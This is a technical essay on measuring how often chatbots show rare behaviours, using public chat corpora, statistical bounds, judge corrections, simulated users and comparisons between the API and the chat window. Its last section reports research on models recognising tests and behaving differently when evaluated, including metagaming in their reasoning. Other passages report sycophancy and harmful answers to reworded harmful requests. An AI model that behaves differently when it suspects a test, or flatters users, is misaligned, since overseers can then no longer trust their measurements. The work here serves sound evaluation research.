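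Measurements that are easier to collect can also recover some precision. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* starts from carefully labelled responses and adjusts their average using such a measurement, for example a judge model's score, from a larger set. If the labelled responses happen to have higher judge scores than the larger set, the method adjusts the estimate downwards. The deployment-weighted version still requires both of the conditions above.

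### When prompts in one category behave differently

The second condition is hard to satisfy because a category such as "health" includes very different prompts. One person might ask how much protein is in an egg, while another describes three weeks of chest pain and asks whether to see a doctor. If these kinds of prompts make up different shares of the health category in WildChat and ChatGPT, the health rates will differ even after reweighting. Suh and Chang found that a classifier could still tell corpora apart after their subjects had been matched, which suggests that such differences are common.

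Reweighting can make an estimate worse. If the rate for health questions were 2% in WildChat but 0.3% in ChatGPT, the true overall rate would be about 0.11%. The unweighted estimate of 0.12% would be almost right, while the reweighted estimate of 0.21% would be nearly double the true rate.

Wording alone can greatly change the chance of a harmful response. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways that weren't meant to trick the tested models. This chance often changed by several orders of magnitude. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in eight million for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 28% when the question was reworded to ask for the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances.

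That example shows the most harmful of the 25 rewordings, so it exaggerates the typical effect. The requests were also harmful, and a small change to such a request can determine whether a model refuses. Benign prompts may be less sensitive. Still, any reasonable set of categories would put both versions of the question in the same category.

Prompts in narrower categories are more alike, but each category has fewer of them. Dividing the 110 health prompts among 20 subtopics would leave an average of five or six in each, and some subtopics would probably have none. The narrower categories would then meet the second condition but fail the first.

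### How far apart the two rates can be

Without any assumption about how prompts behave, p(x) can be anything from 0 to 1, and the earlier bound on the difference between the two rates is simply the total variation distance d. To prove it, let S be the set of prompts that are more common in deployment than in the corpus. Then

r(P) − r(Q) = Σ_S [P(x) − Q(x)] · p(x) − Σ_rest [Q(x) − P(x)] · p(x)

where the second sum covers all the other prompts. The differences in the first pair of brackets add up to d over S, and those in the second pair also add up to d. Since p(x) is at most 1, the first sum is at most d, and the second sum is at least 0. The rate in deployment can therefore exceed the rate on the corpus by at most d. Exchanging P and Q gives the same limit in the other direction.

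A model that misbehaved on every prompt in S and on no others would reach this limit exactly, so no smaller bound can hold for all models.

For rare behaviours, the bound is too loose to be useful. The distance between WildChat and ChatGPT is at least 0.32, so a rate of 0.12% on WildChat is compatible with a rate of 32% in ChatGPT. Even if the researcher knew that p(x) never exceeded 2%, the difference could still be 0.32 × 2% = 0.64 percentage points, about five times the measured rate.

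To guarantee an error below 0.1 percentage points without such knowledge, d would have to be at most 0.001. She couldn't confirm a distance that small with 10,000 prompts, because chance alone makes two samples from the same source differ by more. Any useful claim about a rare behaviour therefore requires evidence about how the model responds to particular kinds of prompt, as well as about how similar the corpora look.

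### What it means to find no cases

Even with a perfectly representative corpus, a rare behaviour may not appear. If the true rate is r and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no case in n responses is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so

r ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur traces the approach to 1983 work by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests. For example, an evaluator needs 299 prompts without a harmful response to rule out a harm rate of 1% at this level of confidence.

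The table applies the rule to several sample sizes. It also shows what to expect when the true rate is 35 per 100,000, about the rate at which GPT-5.4 claimed real-world experiences in ChatGPT.

| Responses | Upper limit if there are no cases | Expected cases at 35 per 100,000 | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 per 100,000 | 0.35 | 70% |
| 10,000 | 30 per 100,000 | 3.5 | 3% |
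| 100,000 | 3 per 100,000 | 35 | Practically zero |

With 10,000 responses, the researcher would probably see the behaviour, but she couldn't measure its rate well. If she found three cases, the 95% interval would run from about 6 to 88 per 100,000. With 35 cases in 100,000 responses, it would run from about 24 to 49. To get within 20% of the true rate, she would need about 96 cases, which would take about 270,000 responses.

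Comparing models also takes many prompts. If one model has a rate of 35 per 100,000 and another has twice that, a standard statistical test needs about 67,000 responses from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kaur gives a similar warning about results with no cases. Getting no harmful responses to 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so that result barely helps to decide whether a developer has halved the rate.

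These limits apply to OpenAI too. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they calculated that a behaviour would have to occur about 2.9 times per 100,000 conversations to reliably appear ten times. They also note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

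When a behaviour doesn't appear in the sample, a forecast of zero makes the multiplicative error infinite or undefined. Williams and colleagues avoid this by replacing the share k/n with (k + ½)/(n + 1). With no cases in 10,000 responses, this gives 5 per 100,000. That figure comes mostly from the added half case, so an outsider who finds no cases would do better to report the upper limit of 30 per 100,000.

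### Prompts from the same tree or the same writer

The rule of three and the intervals above assume that the prompts are independent, but prompts from the same OpenAssistant conversation tree are not. If the opening request leads the model to talk about "its" childhood, the follow-ups may well do so too, so three cases from one tree are weaker evidence than three from separate trees. Messages by the same writer also tend to share subjects and phrasing.

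If the prompts come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between responses in the same group, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]

With ρ = 0, every prompt counts fully. With ρ = 1, each group counts as a single prompt.

Prolific writers greatly reduce the effective number of prompts even if ρ is small. Suppose 1,000 volunteers write ten prompts each and ρ is 0.05. The 10,000 prompts are then worth about 6,900 independent ones. Now suppose 20 volunteers write 250 prompts each and another 1,000 write five each. When group sizes vary, m in the formula becomes Σm²/Σm, the average size of the group that a randomly chosen prompt belongs to. Here m is 127.5, so the 10,000 prompts are worth only about 1,400 independent ones. If none of them produced the behaviour, the upper limit on its rate would be roughly 3/1,400, or 0.2%, instead of the 0.03% that 10,000 independent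 prompts would give.

These values of ρ are invented, and the true value differs between behaviours. The researcher can avoid estimating ρ by using only opening prompts and resampling the writers, since OpenAssistant's data identify each contributor. She draws writers at random with replacement, includes all of each chosen writer's opening prompts, and calculates the rate. She repeats this a thousand times and uses the middle 95% of the results as her interval. This doesn't work if she found no cases of the behaviour, because every resample would also have none.

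Generating several responses to each prompt has the same limitation. Suppose only one prompt in 1,000 can trigger a behaviour, and the model shows it in 35% of responses to those prompts, so the overall rate is 35 per 100,000. Ten responses to each of 10,000 prompts would estimate that rate only about as precisely as single responses to 24,000 separate prompts. Generating more responses per prompt could not raise that equivalent above about 29,000, because the sample would still contain only about ten prompts that trigger the behaviour.

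### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge's false flags can outnumber the real cases of a rare behaviour, but the researcher can correct for them if she knows the judge's error rates. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of clean responses that it correctly leaves alone. In these terms, the earlier formula for the measured rate is sensitivity · r + (1 − specificity) · (1 − r), and solving it for the true rate r gives

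r = (measured + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Since Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, epidemiologists have used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for judge models, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way. Both estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a separate group of responses whose correct labels are known.

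Our researcher measured 0.3%. The next table shows the corrected rate if her judge has a sensitivity of 90%.

| Clean responses wrongly flagged | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33% |
| 0.1% | 0.22% |
| 0.2% | 0.11% |
| 0.3% | 0% |
| 0.4% | −0.11% |

The corrected rate depends almost entirely on tenths of a percentage point in the judge's specificity, and measuring those takes many hand-checked responses. If she checked 1,000 clean responses by hand and the judge had flagged none of them, the upper limit on the false flag rate from the rule of three would still be 0.3%, enough to explain every flag in her study. To lower the limit to 0.03%, she would need 10,000 clean responses in the calibration set, as many as in the study.

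Calibration errors carry over into the corrected rate, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that they grow in proportion to 1/J, where J is the denominator of the correction. The variance of the estimate grows with 1/J². With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity near 100%, J is about 0.9, so the amplification is small. But even without amplification, an error of 0.1 percentage points is more than three times the rate of a behaviour that occurs in 0.03% of responses.

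The same paper warns against using one calibration for several models. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 0.1%, but the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the first model's clean responses and 0.3% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more informally. If the researcher corrects both with the first model's calibration, she gets 0.1% for the first and 0.32% for the second, so the second appears about three times as bad only because the judge wrongly flags more of its clean responses.

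For a rare behaviour, reading every flagged response is usually better than relying on the correction, and thirty responses take only an hour or two. However, this doesn't find cases the judge missed. Checking a random 1,000 unflagged responses would help little, because finding none would again leave an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of missed cases. Reading the unflagged responses that the judge rated most doubtful is more likely to find them.

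### Forecasting behaviours too rare to count

Several recent methods estimate rare probabilities without waiting for enough cases to count. Jones and colleagues use the fact that some test prompts come closer than others to producing a behaviour. They first estimate p(x) for each prompt and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p(x))

They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it. Extending the line gives the score that one prompt in 100,000 should exceed, even if the test had only 1,000 prompts.

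When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest p(x) among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts depend on only ten prompts, so they can change noticeably with a different test set. The method is also better suited to predicting whether any user will get a dangerous answer than to estimating prevalence. The researcher studying claims of human experience wants an average over ordinary prompts, and the most extreme prompt may contribute little to that average.

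Angell and colleagues estimate p(x) for a single prompt more efficiently. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, collect responses from this altered version, and weight each response by

(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the altered model)

Sampling from an altered model and reweighting the responses took 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. As before, the altered model must be able to produce every response the original can. Researchers can calculate both probabilities in each response's weight exactly, but they can't do this for users' prompts, because no one knows the probability that a ChatGPT user will type a particular message. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which rules out most commercial chatbots.

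*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour from a model's responses alone. The method generates prompts by a fixed random procedure, keeps those with the most extreme responses, generates variations of these, and repeats. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. The paper used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often 12 models produce extremely long answers and how often ten of them repeat themselves endlessly.

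However, the procedure builds prompts from random points in another language model's vocabulary space, so they are presumably unlike anything a user would type. Eshra and colleagues write that their probabilities are controlled reference measures, not estimates of prevalence in deployment. Their estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution, even for the same model.

Williams and colleagues suggest applying the idea to real conversations by sampling more of those likely to cause misbehaviour and then correcting for the selection. An outside researcher could do this with WildChat by sending the model many more of the conversations in which users ask about its life or opinions, and giving each a smaller weight. She would find more cases of misbehaviour with the same number of prompts, but she would still need to know how common such conversations are in ChatGPT to estimate the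 rate there.

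## What earlier turns, tools and the chatbot interface change

When someone uses ChatGPT, the model receives the latest message together with the earlier conversation, OpenAI's instructions, and perhaps notes about the user or web search results. A researcher who sends OpenAssistant prompts to an API must decide how much of the recorded conversation to include. She usually has to do without the other context, and weighting the prompts differently can't supply it.

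### Three ways to use a recorded dialogue

Suppose a corpus contains this dialogue. A user asks for a town near Lisbon for a weekend trip, and the assistant suggests Sintra and Évora. The user picks "the second one" and asks where to eat. The assistant names a restaurant, and the user asks whether the assistant has been there. Our researcher, who wants to know how often a new model claims to have had human experiences, could use it in three ways.

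She could send only the first message. The new model would list some towns, and the test would end before the question most likely to prompt the behaviour. Testing only with opening messages underestimates the rate of any behaviour that tends to happen later in a conversation.

She could send the full prefix, including the recorded assistant's replies, and have the new model answer the last message. OpenAI's replays work this way. The question about the restaurant now makes sense, but it refers to a recommendation the new model never made. If the recorded assistant had called the place "my favourite", the new model might reply as if it had a favourite restaurant, even if it would never have written that itself.

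Or she could send the user's messages one at a time and let the new model answer each. All the replies are then its own, but the user's messages still respond to the old assistant. If the new model suggests Setúbal and Óbidos, "the second one" now means Óbidos, and if it asks whether the user has a car instead, the phrase refers to nothing. The last message may ask about a restaurant that the new model never mentioned.

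A formula makes the differences precise. Let u₁ and u₂ be the user's first two messages and a₁ the reply between them. Let m(a₁ | u₁) be the chance that the new model writes a₁, and U(u₂ | u₁, a₁) the chance that the user then writes u₂. This prefix occurs in deployment with probability

P(u₁) · m(a₁ | u₁) · U(u₂ | u₁, a₁)

Sending only opening messages keeps the first factor and drops the other two. Sending the full prefix replaces m with the old assistant's probabilities. Replaying the user's messages keeps m but draws u₂ from U(u₂ | u₁, b₁), where b₁ is the old assistant's reply, which is not in the new model's context.

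Replaying user messages to a new model causes more problems the more often they refer to earlier replies. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the later user messages in real conversations as new requests that a model could answer without the history, 30.5% as concrete feedback on an earlier reply, and 33.1% as follow-ups without concrete feedback. Only the new requests can be reliably replayed after different replies, though some feedback still makes sense, such as "Use Python instead of Java" when the new model also wrote Java.

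If the types of follow-up were independent, all four follow-ups in a conversation with five user messages would be new requests only about 1.8% of the time (0.364⁴). The real share is probably higher, because some people ask unrelated questions in one chat. But many long conversations would still stop making sense at some point.

Even opening messages may reflect the assistant users were used to. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied the opening requests of 7,955 WildChat users and found that most settled on a few ways of phrasing requests within a handful of chats. When users switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to experiment again. The study is observational, so it can't establish that the new model caused the change, but requests from 2023 may well be phrased in ways that suited that year's models.

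### Continuing a conversation that someone else wrote

Huang and colleagues tested how much earlier replies matter using 350 English conversations of five to ten exchanges, 200 from WildChat and 150 from ShareLM, which combines several chat collections. Four models answered every user message after the first, once with the full history and once with a placeholder replacing each earlier assistant reply. GPT-5 then judged which answer was better. In the main experiment, the history contained other chatbots' original replies. A second experiment used the tested model's own replies.

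Removing the recorded replies clearly worsened the answers of three of the four models. When the history instead contained the models' own replies, removing them worsened the answers of only Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2. GPT-OSS-20B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 did about as well or better without them. The DeepSeek result is fragile, because the model did slightly better with the full history when the judge saw only its final answers and not its reasoning. Still, whether earlier replies help or hurt a model seems to depend partly on who wrote them.

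Keeping only the latest exchange, or a one-sentence summary of each reply, preserved quality for three of the four models in the main experiment. Deleting the whole history, including the user's earlier messages, made all four worse. The recent exchange and the user's own words therefore seem to contain most of what a good answer needs. This may not hold for unwanted behaviour, which can depend on a much earlier remark.

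Errors also spread from one reply to the next. Huang and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for such errors in 729 responses from GPT-5.2 and found them in 104, or 14.3%. In one conversation, a user asked for code that analysed data with a different method, but the model kept a setting that suited only the old one.

For the three most common kinds of error, they then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the errors disappeared in all 96 cases. This result is less conclusive than it sounds, because a model can't copy faulty code from a history that no longer contains it, and some errors would also have disappeared if the model had answered again with the original history.

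In one answer to the altered histories, however, GPT-5.2 apologised that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies", but the researchers had inserted the text. A model can evidently treat whatever appears on the assistant's side of a conversation as its own.

This is a particular problem with OpenAssistant, because people wrote most of the assistant's replies. People have childhoods and favourite restaurants, and a volunteer playing the assistant could easily mention one. In an invented example, a model claims a human experience in 0.3% of its replies when the history contains no such claim, and in 30% when it does. If the model writes its own first reply, the rate in its second reply is

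0.003 × 30% + 0.997 × 0.3% ≈ 0.39%

If a volunteer wrote the first reply, and 5% of volunteers' replies contain such a claim, the rate is

0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 0.3% ≈ 1.8%

The corpus would make the behaviour look more than four times as common as it is. Removing every prefix that already contains a claim would give an estimate of 0.3%. This is closer but slightly too low, because a deployed model sometimes builds on its own earlier claims.

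OpenAI's replays don't help much in estimating this effect because their prefixes came from earlier models in the same series. Huang and colleagues didn't test human-written replies either. Our researcher could run a small test with OpenAssistant follow-ups that make sense after almost any reply. She would send each one twice, once after the volunteer's reply and once after the model's own. If the two rates were similar, she would have less reason to worry about the volunteers' replies.

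### The API and the chat window

A chat website or app adds a system prompt, which may contain instructions about how the assistant should describe itself. The website or app may also insert stored facts about the user, search the web, open attached files, block a response or pass the conversation to a different model. An API user can imitate some of this, but companies don't fully disclose how their products work.

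In the API study described in the first section, Wang, Baumann and colleagues tested two GPT models, three Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash at two reasoning settings between March and May 2026. Their nine benchmarks covered general ability, factual knowledge, social bias and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). They sent each question five times through the API and five times through the chatbot interface, using new accounts with memory turned off and a fresh chat for each question. They also turned off tools, except in Gemini, which they could only instruct not to search the web. The gaps they found between the API and the interface therefore don't measure the effects of memory or tools.

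Every system had a lower average score in the chat window than through the API, by between 1.9 and 4.6 percentage points. The overall average drop of 3.4 points understates how much individual results changed, because scores on some benchmarks were higher in the chat window and partly offset the drops on others. For the five systems whose supposed system prompts have circulated publicly, the average absolute gap on a benchmark was 6.5 points. Adding those prompts to the API requests reduced it only to 6.4.

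For a study of behaviour, the most worrying gap between the chat window and the API is in sycophancy. The sycophancy benchmark pairs a person's account of a dispute with a version that reverses who is in the wrong, and measures how often the model sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 28.4 percentage points more often in the chat window than through the API, so an API test would have made it look much less sycophantic than it was for chat users.

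Some rankings also changed, as these scores show.

| Benchmark | System | API | Chat window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| Social bias | GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Common sense | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 88.3% |
| Common sense | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3% | 89.0% |

Chance may explain part of the reversal on social bias, which was measured with 200 questions. The average rank correlation between the two routes was 0.52, but it varied with how far apart the systems' scores were. It was 0.96 on factual knowledge, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, and 0.11 on an exam-style test where every system scored between about 92% and 96%. API results are therefore better evidence for large differences between models than for small ones.

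Other studies found that scores can be higher through the API or on the web, so researchers can't apply a standard correction to API results. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far chatbots endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 56 conversations about conspiracies, mania and pseudo-science. A language model played the user for 20 turns. Research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand, or a program sent them to the API. Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and other harmful behaviour as in ChatGPT. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction. OpenAI's documentation describes the two API versions used in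 the study as ways to test the models behind ChatGPT.

The results also depended on the test date. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten harmful behaviours for every helpful one when tested through the same API on SpiralBench, an earlier benchmark by Kirgis's co-author Sam Paech. In October, Kirgis and colleagues used the same opening prompts and found roughly the reverse. The exact ratios are uncertain because each condition had only 14 conversations and agreement between graders was moderate, but sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

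Testing the chat window directly is slow. Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, and at that pace 10,000 prompts would take more than eight days. They released their testing software, but companies' terms of service may prohibit automated use of the websites.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

OpenAssistant prompts come without user accounts, so testing them through an API shows at best how the chatbot would treat a new user. Regular users may have months of saved memories. To see how answers differ in real accounts, Wang, Ho and Koyejo had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States paste the researchers' prompts into their own accounts and copy back the answers (*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, 2025).

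When asked to recommend companies, the API version named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in users' accounts. An API test would therefore have overestimated how often the chatbot recommends Tesla by a factor of 2.7. Personalisation may not explain the whole difference, because the accounts also had the product's system prompt and other features. To isolate its effect, researchers would need to compare the same accounts with memory on and off. The models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also old now.

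Wang, Ho and Koyejo tried to reproduce through the API the variety of answers that real accounts receive. They gave the model either a random WildChat conversation, the one most relevant to the question, or a description of an imaginary user. The descriptions generally made the answers more varied than those from real accounts, while the WildChat conversations left them less varied.

With random WildChat conversations added to its context, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer to 23% of 514 exam questions that differed from all its answers in ten ordinary API runs. Another ten ordinary runs would presumably have produced some new answers too, so personal context can't account for all of them.

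Recruiting users also limits the number of prompts. The study used only 13, because people dropped out of longer surveys during pilot testing. Even if all 800 participants answered every prompt, the study would collect 10,400 responses. Our researcher collects about as many from OpenAssistant, but to 10,000 prompts instead of 13. A researcher could sensibly combine the two methods by measuring rates on the large corpus and having real users try a few of the prompts that triggered the behaviour.

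### Failures that need tools or long tasks

A text-only corpus can't be used to measure how often a chatbot misreads attached spreadsheets, because it contains none. Similarly, a model that has no files and runs no programs can't delete the wrong file or overlook a warning in a program's output. p(x) is zero for such failures on every prompt in the test.

Testing without tools can also make a measured rate too high. If someone asks for tomorrow's weather, a chatbot with web search can look it up. The same model without search must either make up a forecast or say that it doesn't know, so a test through the bare API may overstate how often the chatbot invents facts in deployment.

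Long tasks give a model many more opportunities to fail. Williams and colleagues write that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. If each call had an independent 0.1% chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one in a task with 200 calls would be

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

A test of single responses would give 0.1%. Mistakes aren't independent, since one wrong assumption can spoil many later steps, and an agent can notice and fix other mistakes. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower, and short chats contain no information about it. This fits OpenAI's finding that WildChat was the worst guide to behaviours associated with agentic use.

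Recording the tool results along with the messages solves only part of the problem, because a new model may make a tool call that the old one never made, and the recording will have no result for it. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tool results. They used about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. A judge model tried to tell the real continuation of each task from a simulated one. When the simulating model had no extra information, the judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. When it had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of earlier tool calls and read-only network access, the judge chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

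Stronger evidence of realism is that GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in the simulation and in real use. But this required private code and records, which neither OpenAssistant nor WildChat provides.

Simulated tools can be useful even when they aren't realistic enough to estimate rates. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, tests customer-service agents before customers use them. In these tests, tools that normally depend on stored data return invented results in the correct format. The tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration, and running 100 conversations took less than ten minutes. Nubank uses the simulated tests to choose between versions of an agent, then runs live tests to find out how customers fare.

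### Simulated users as a remedy

A simulated user reads the tested model's reply before writing the next message, so it avoids the mismatch that comes from replaying recorded user turns. In the earlier formula, it replaces U with an estimate of how people would respond, so the result depends on how good that estimate is.

The conversations that Kirgis and colleagues ran show why researchers might want simulated users despite this weakness. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested seeking outside help at similar overall rates. But GPT-4o's suggestions peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent and peaked near the end. GPT-5's timing is presumably better for someone whose beliefs become more extreme as the conversation goes on. A test on opening messages couldn't have found this difference in timing, and replaying fixed user messages would have made the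 later turns hard to interpret.

The same study shows how unrealistic simulated users can be. One agreed to call a crisis line, then said it was in an ambulance and later at the hospital, apparently chatting with GPT-5 the whole time. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't calibrate their simulated user on real conversations.

Training simulated users on recorded chats can make them more realistic, but Suh and Chang found that they also pick up the habits of the training corpus. A simulated user trained on OpenAssistant would probably write clear messages without typos and might keep asking questions after a real user would have left, because that project's rules and settings encouraged both.

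Our researcher could run the same test with two simulated users trained on different corpora. If one model produced more claims of human experience than another with both simulated users, she could be more confident in that ranking. If the rates for the same model differed threefold between the simulated users, she should report both rates. Even close agreement wouldn't validate the rates, because both corpora could lack the same material, such as private conversations that people never published.

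## Whether models recognise these prompts as tests or have been trained on them

Even if a corpus matches the subjects that users raise, it can give the wrong rate, because the model may recognise the prompts as a test and respond differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that the error can be in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

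A model can only use the text it receives to tell a test from real use. It would treat a corpus prompt and a user's message alike if the two were identical and came with the same system prompt and other context. Recognition can therefore cause an error only if something in the corpus, such as exam-like wording, reveals that a prompt is a test.

Let e_Q be the share of corpus prompts that the model takes for a test, and e_P the same share in deployment. Let p₁ be the rate of the behaviour when the model suspects a test, and p₀ the rate when it doesn't. If p₁ and p₀ are the same in both settings, then

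r(Q) − r(P) = (e_Q − e_P) · (p₁ − p₀)

Suppose a chatbot claims a human experience in 0.5% of its responses when it treats a prompt as ordinary use and in 0.1% when it treats it as a test. If it treats 60% of the corpus prompts and 5% of real messages as tests, the overall rate will be 0.26% on the corpus and 0.48% in deployment. Even if it never made such claims when it treated a prompt as a test, the corpus rate would be too low by a factor of only about 2.4, because it would still treat 40% of the corpus prompts as ordinary use. The corpus would miss nearly all of a behaviour only if the model treated nearly every prompt as a test.

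Researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean a model's ability to identify a test when asked, the suspicions it states in its reasoning, or sometimes changes in its behaviour. These don't necessarily occur together. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran eight experiments on up to 37 open models and found that only 1 of 15 correlations between their measures was statistically significant.

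### Detecting a test when asked

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's conversations with ChatGPT users, its replays of such conversations, and its responses to traditional tests. The tests included scenarios that tempt a model to scheme, impossible coding tasks and competition mathematics. They measured detection by having a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation, including the response, and classify it as ordinary use or a test. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how the model is being overseen.

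| Measure | ChatGPT traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning states that an alignment test is under way | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% on alignment tests, none detected on tests of ability |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

On all three measures, the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic, so the detector labelled at most about 14% of them as tests.

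The detector seems to have relied largely on obvious features of the prompts' format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". It did equally well on OpenAI's private tests, so it can't have depended on having seen the questions before.

In ordinary traffic, the conversations it wrongly labelled as tests mostly came from people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. This observation is anecdotal, but volunteer-written corpora contain many similar prompts. OpenAssistant's sample question about dividing by zero could come from a homework sheet, and many of Aya's questions read like a quiz. A detector could therefore label far more than 5% of these prompts as tests. They are still much closer to everyday requests than impossible coding tasks are, so the rate for OpenAssistant could fall anywhere in the wide range between 5%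 and 99%.

GPT-5.2 is also no longer a current model, and models seem to be getting better at recognising tests. Li and colleagues asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as tests or deployment. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random deployment transcript, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three closed-model families, the newest model did best.

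### Which conversations count as real use

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of models' ability to recognise tests in 2025. According to Li and colleagues, the study used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and the best of nine frontier models reached an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks. Nayan and colleagues later tested 37 smaller open models on 500 of the study's chat transcripts. The best reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in the original study.

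Later studies took most of their examples of ordinary chat from the public logs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used WildChat, and *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used ShareGPT. Li and colleagues combined several sources, including publicly shared chats.

Li and colleagues also counted 20 prompts from the red-team part of HH-RLHF as deployment, although paid workers wrote them on request, but counted ten items from an Aya evaluation set as tests. Whether prompts written on request count as deployment or tests is evidently a matter of judgement, and published AUROC figures depend partly on that choice.

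The detector's answer also depends on how the question is worded. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind an interaction, it classified at most 5% of the transcripts from two practical benchmarks as tests. When they asked whether the same transcripts came from a benchmark or a production setting, it classified almost all of them as tests. The two questions could also produce different answers for an OpenAssistant prompt, since it may describe a practical need that its writer never had.

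Models may also be detecting a prompt's format rather than whether it is a test. Nayan and colleagues paired benchmark-like and casual formats with both test and deployment contexts, so that format no longer revealed the context. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491, no better than guessing, because it labelled nearly everything in benchmark format as a test. In a volunteer-written corpus, models may therefore treat casual requests as ordinary use and tidy, self-contained questions as benchmark items.

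Recorded assistant replies can also affect the judgement. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like deployment transcripts seemed. Replacing up to the last nine messages with the judging model's own text didn't remove the effect. People wrote most of OpenAssistant's replies, and nobody seems to have measured how test-like a model finds those.

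### Suspicions that a model states

Looking for statements in a model's reasoning that it is being tested avoids suggesting the idea to it. But models often make no such statements. Heidari and colleagues gave six open models 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark and collected three responses to each prompt from each model. Their judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses.

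The same models nevertheless distinguished benchmark prompts from WildChat prompts internally. Heidari and colleagues' probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. On individual prompts, the probe's score had almost no relation to what the model wrote. The probe may have partly detected the differences in topic, style and length between the benchmark prompts and WildChat, although the researchers built it from matched pairs to limit this problem. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore weak evidence that it considers the prompt ordinary use.

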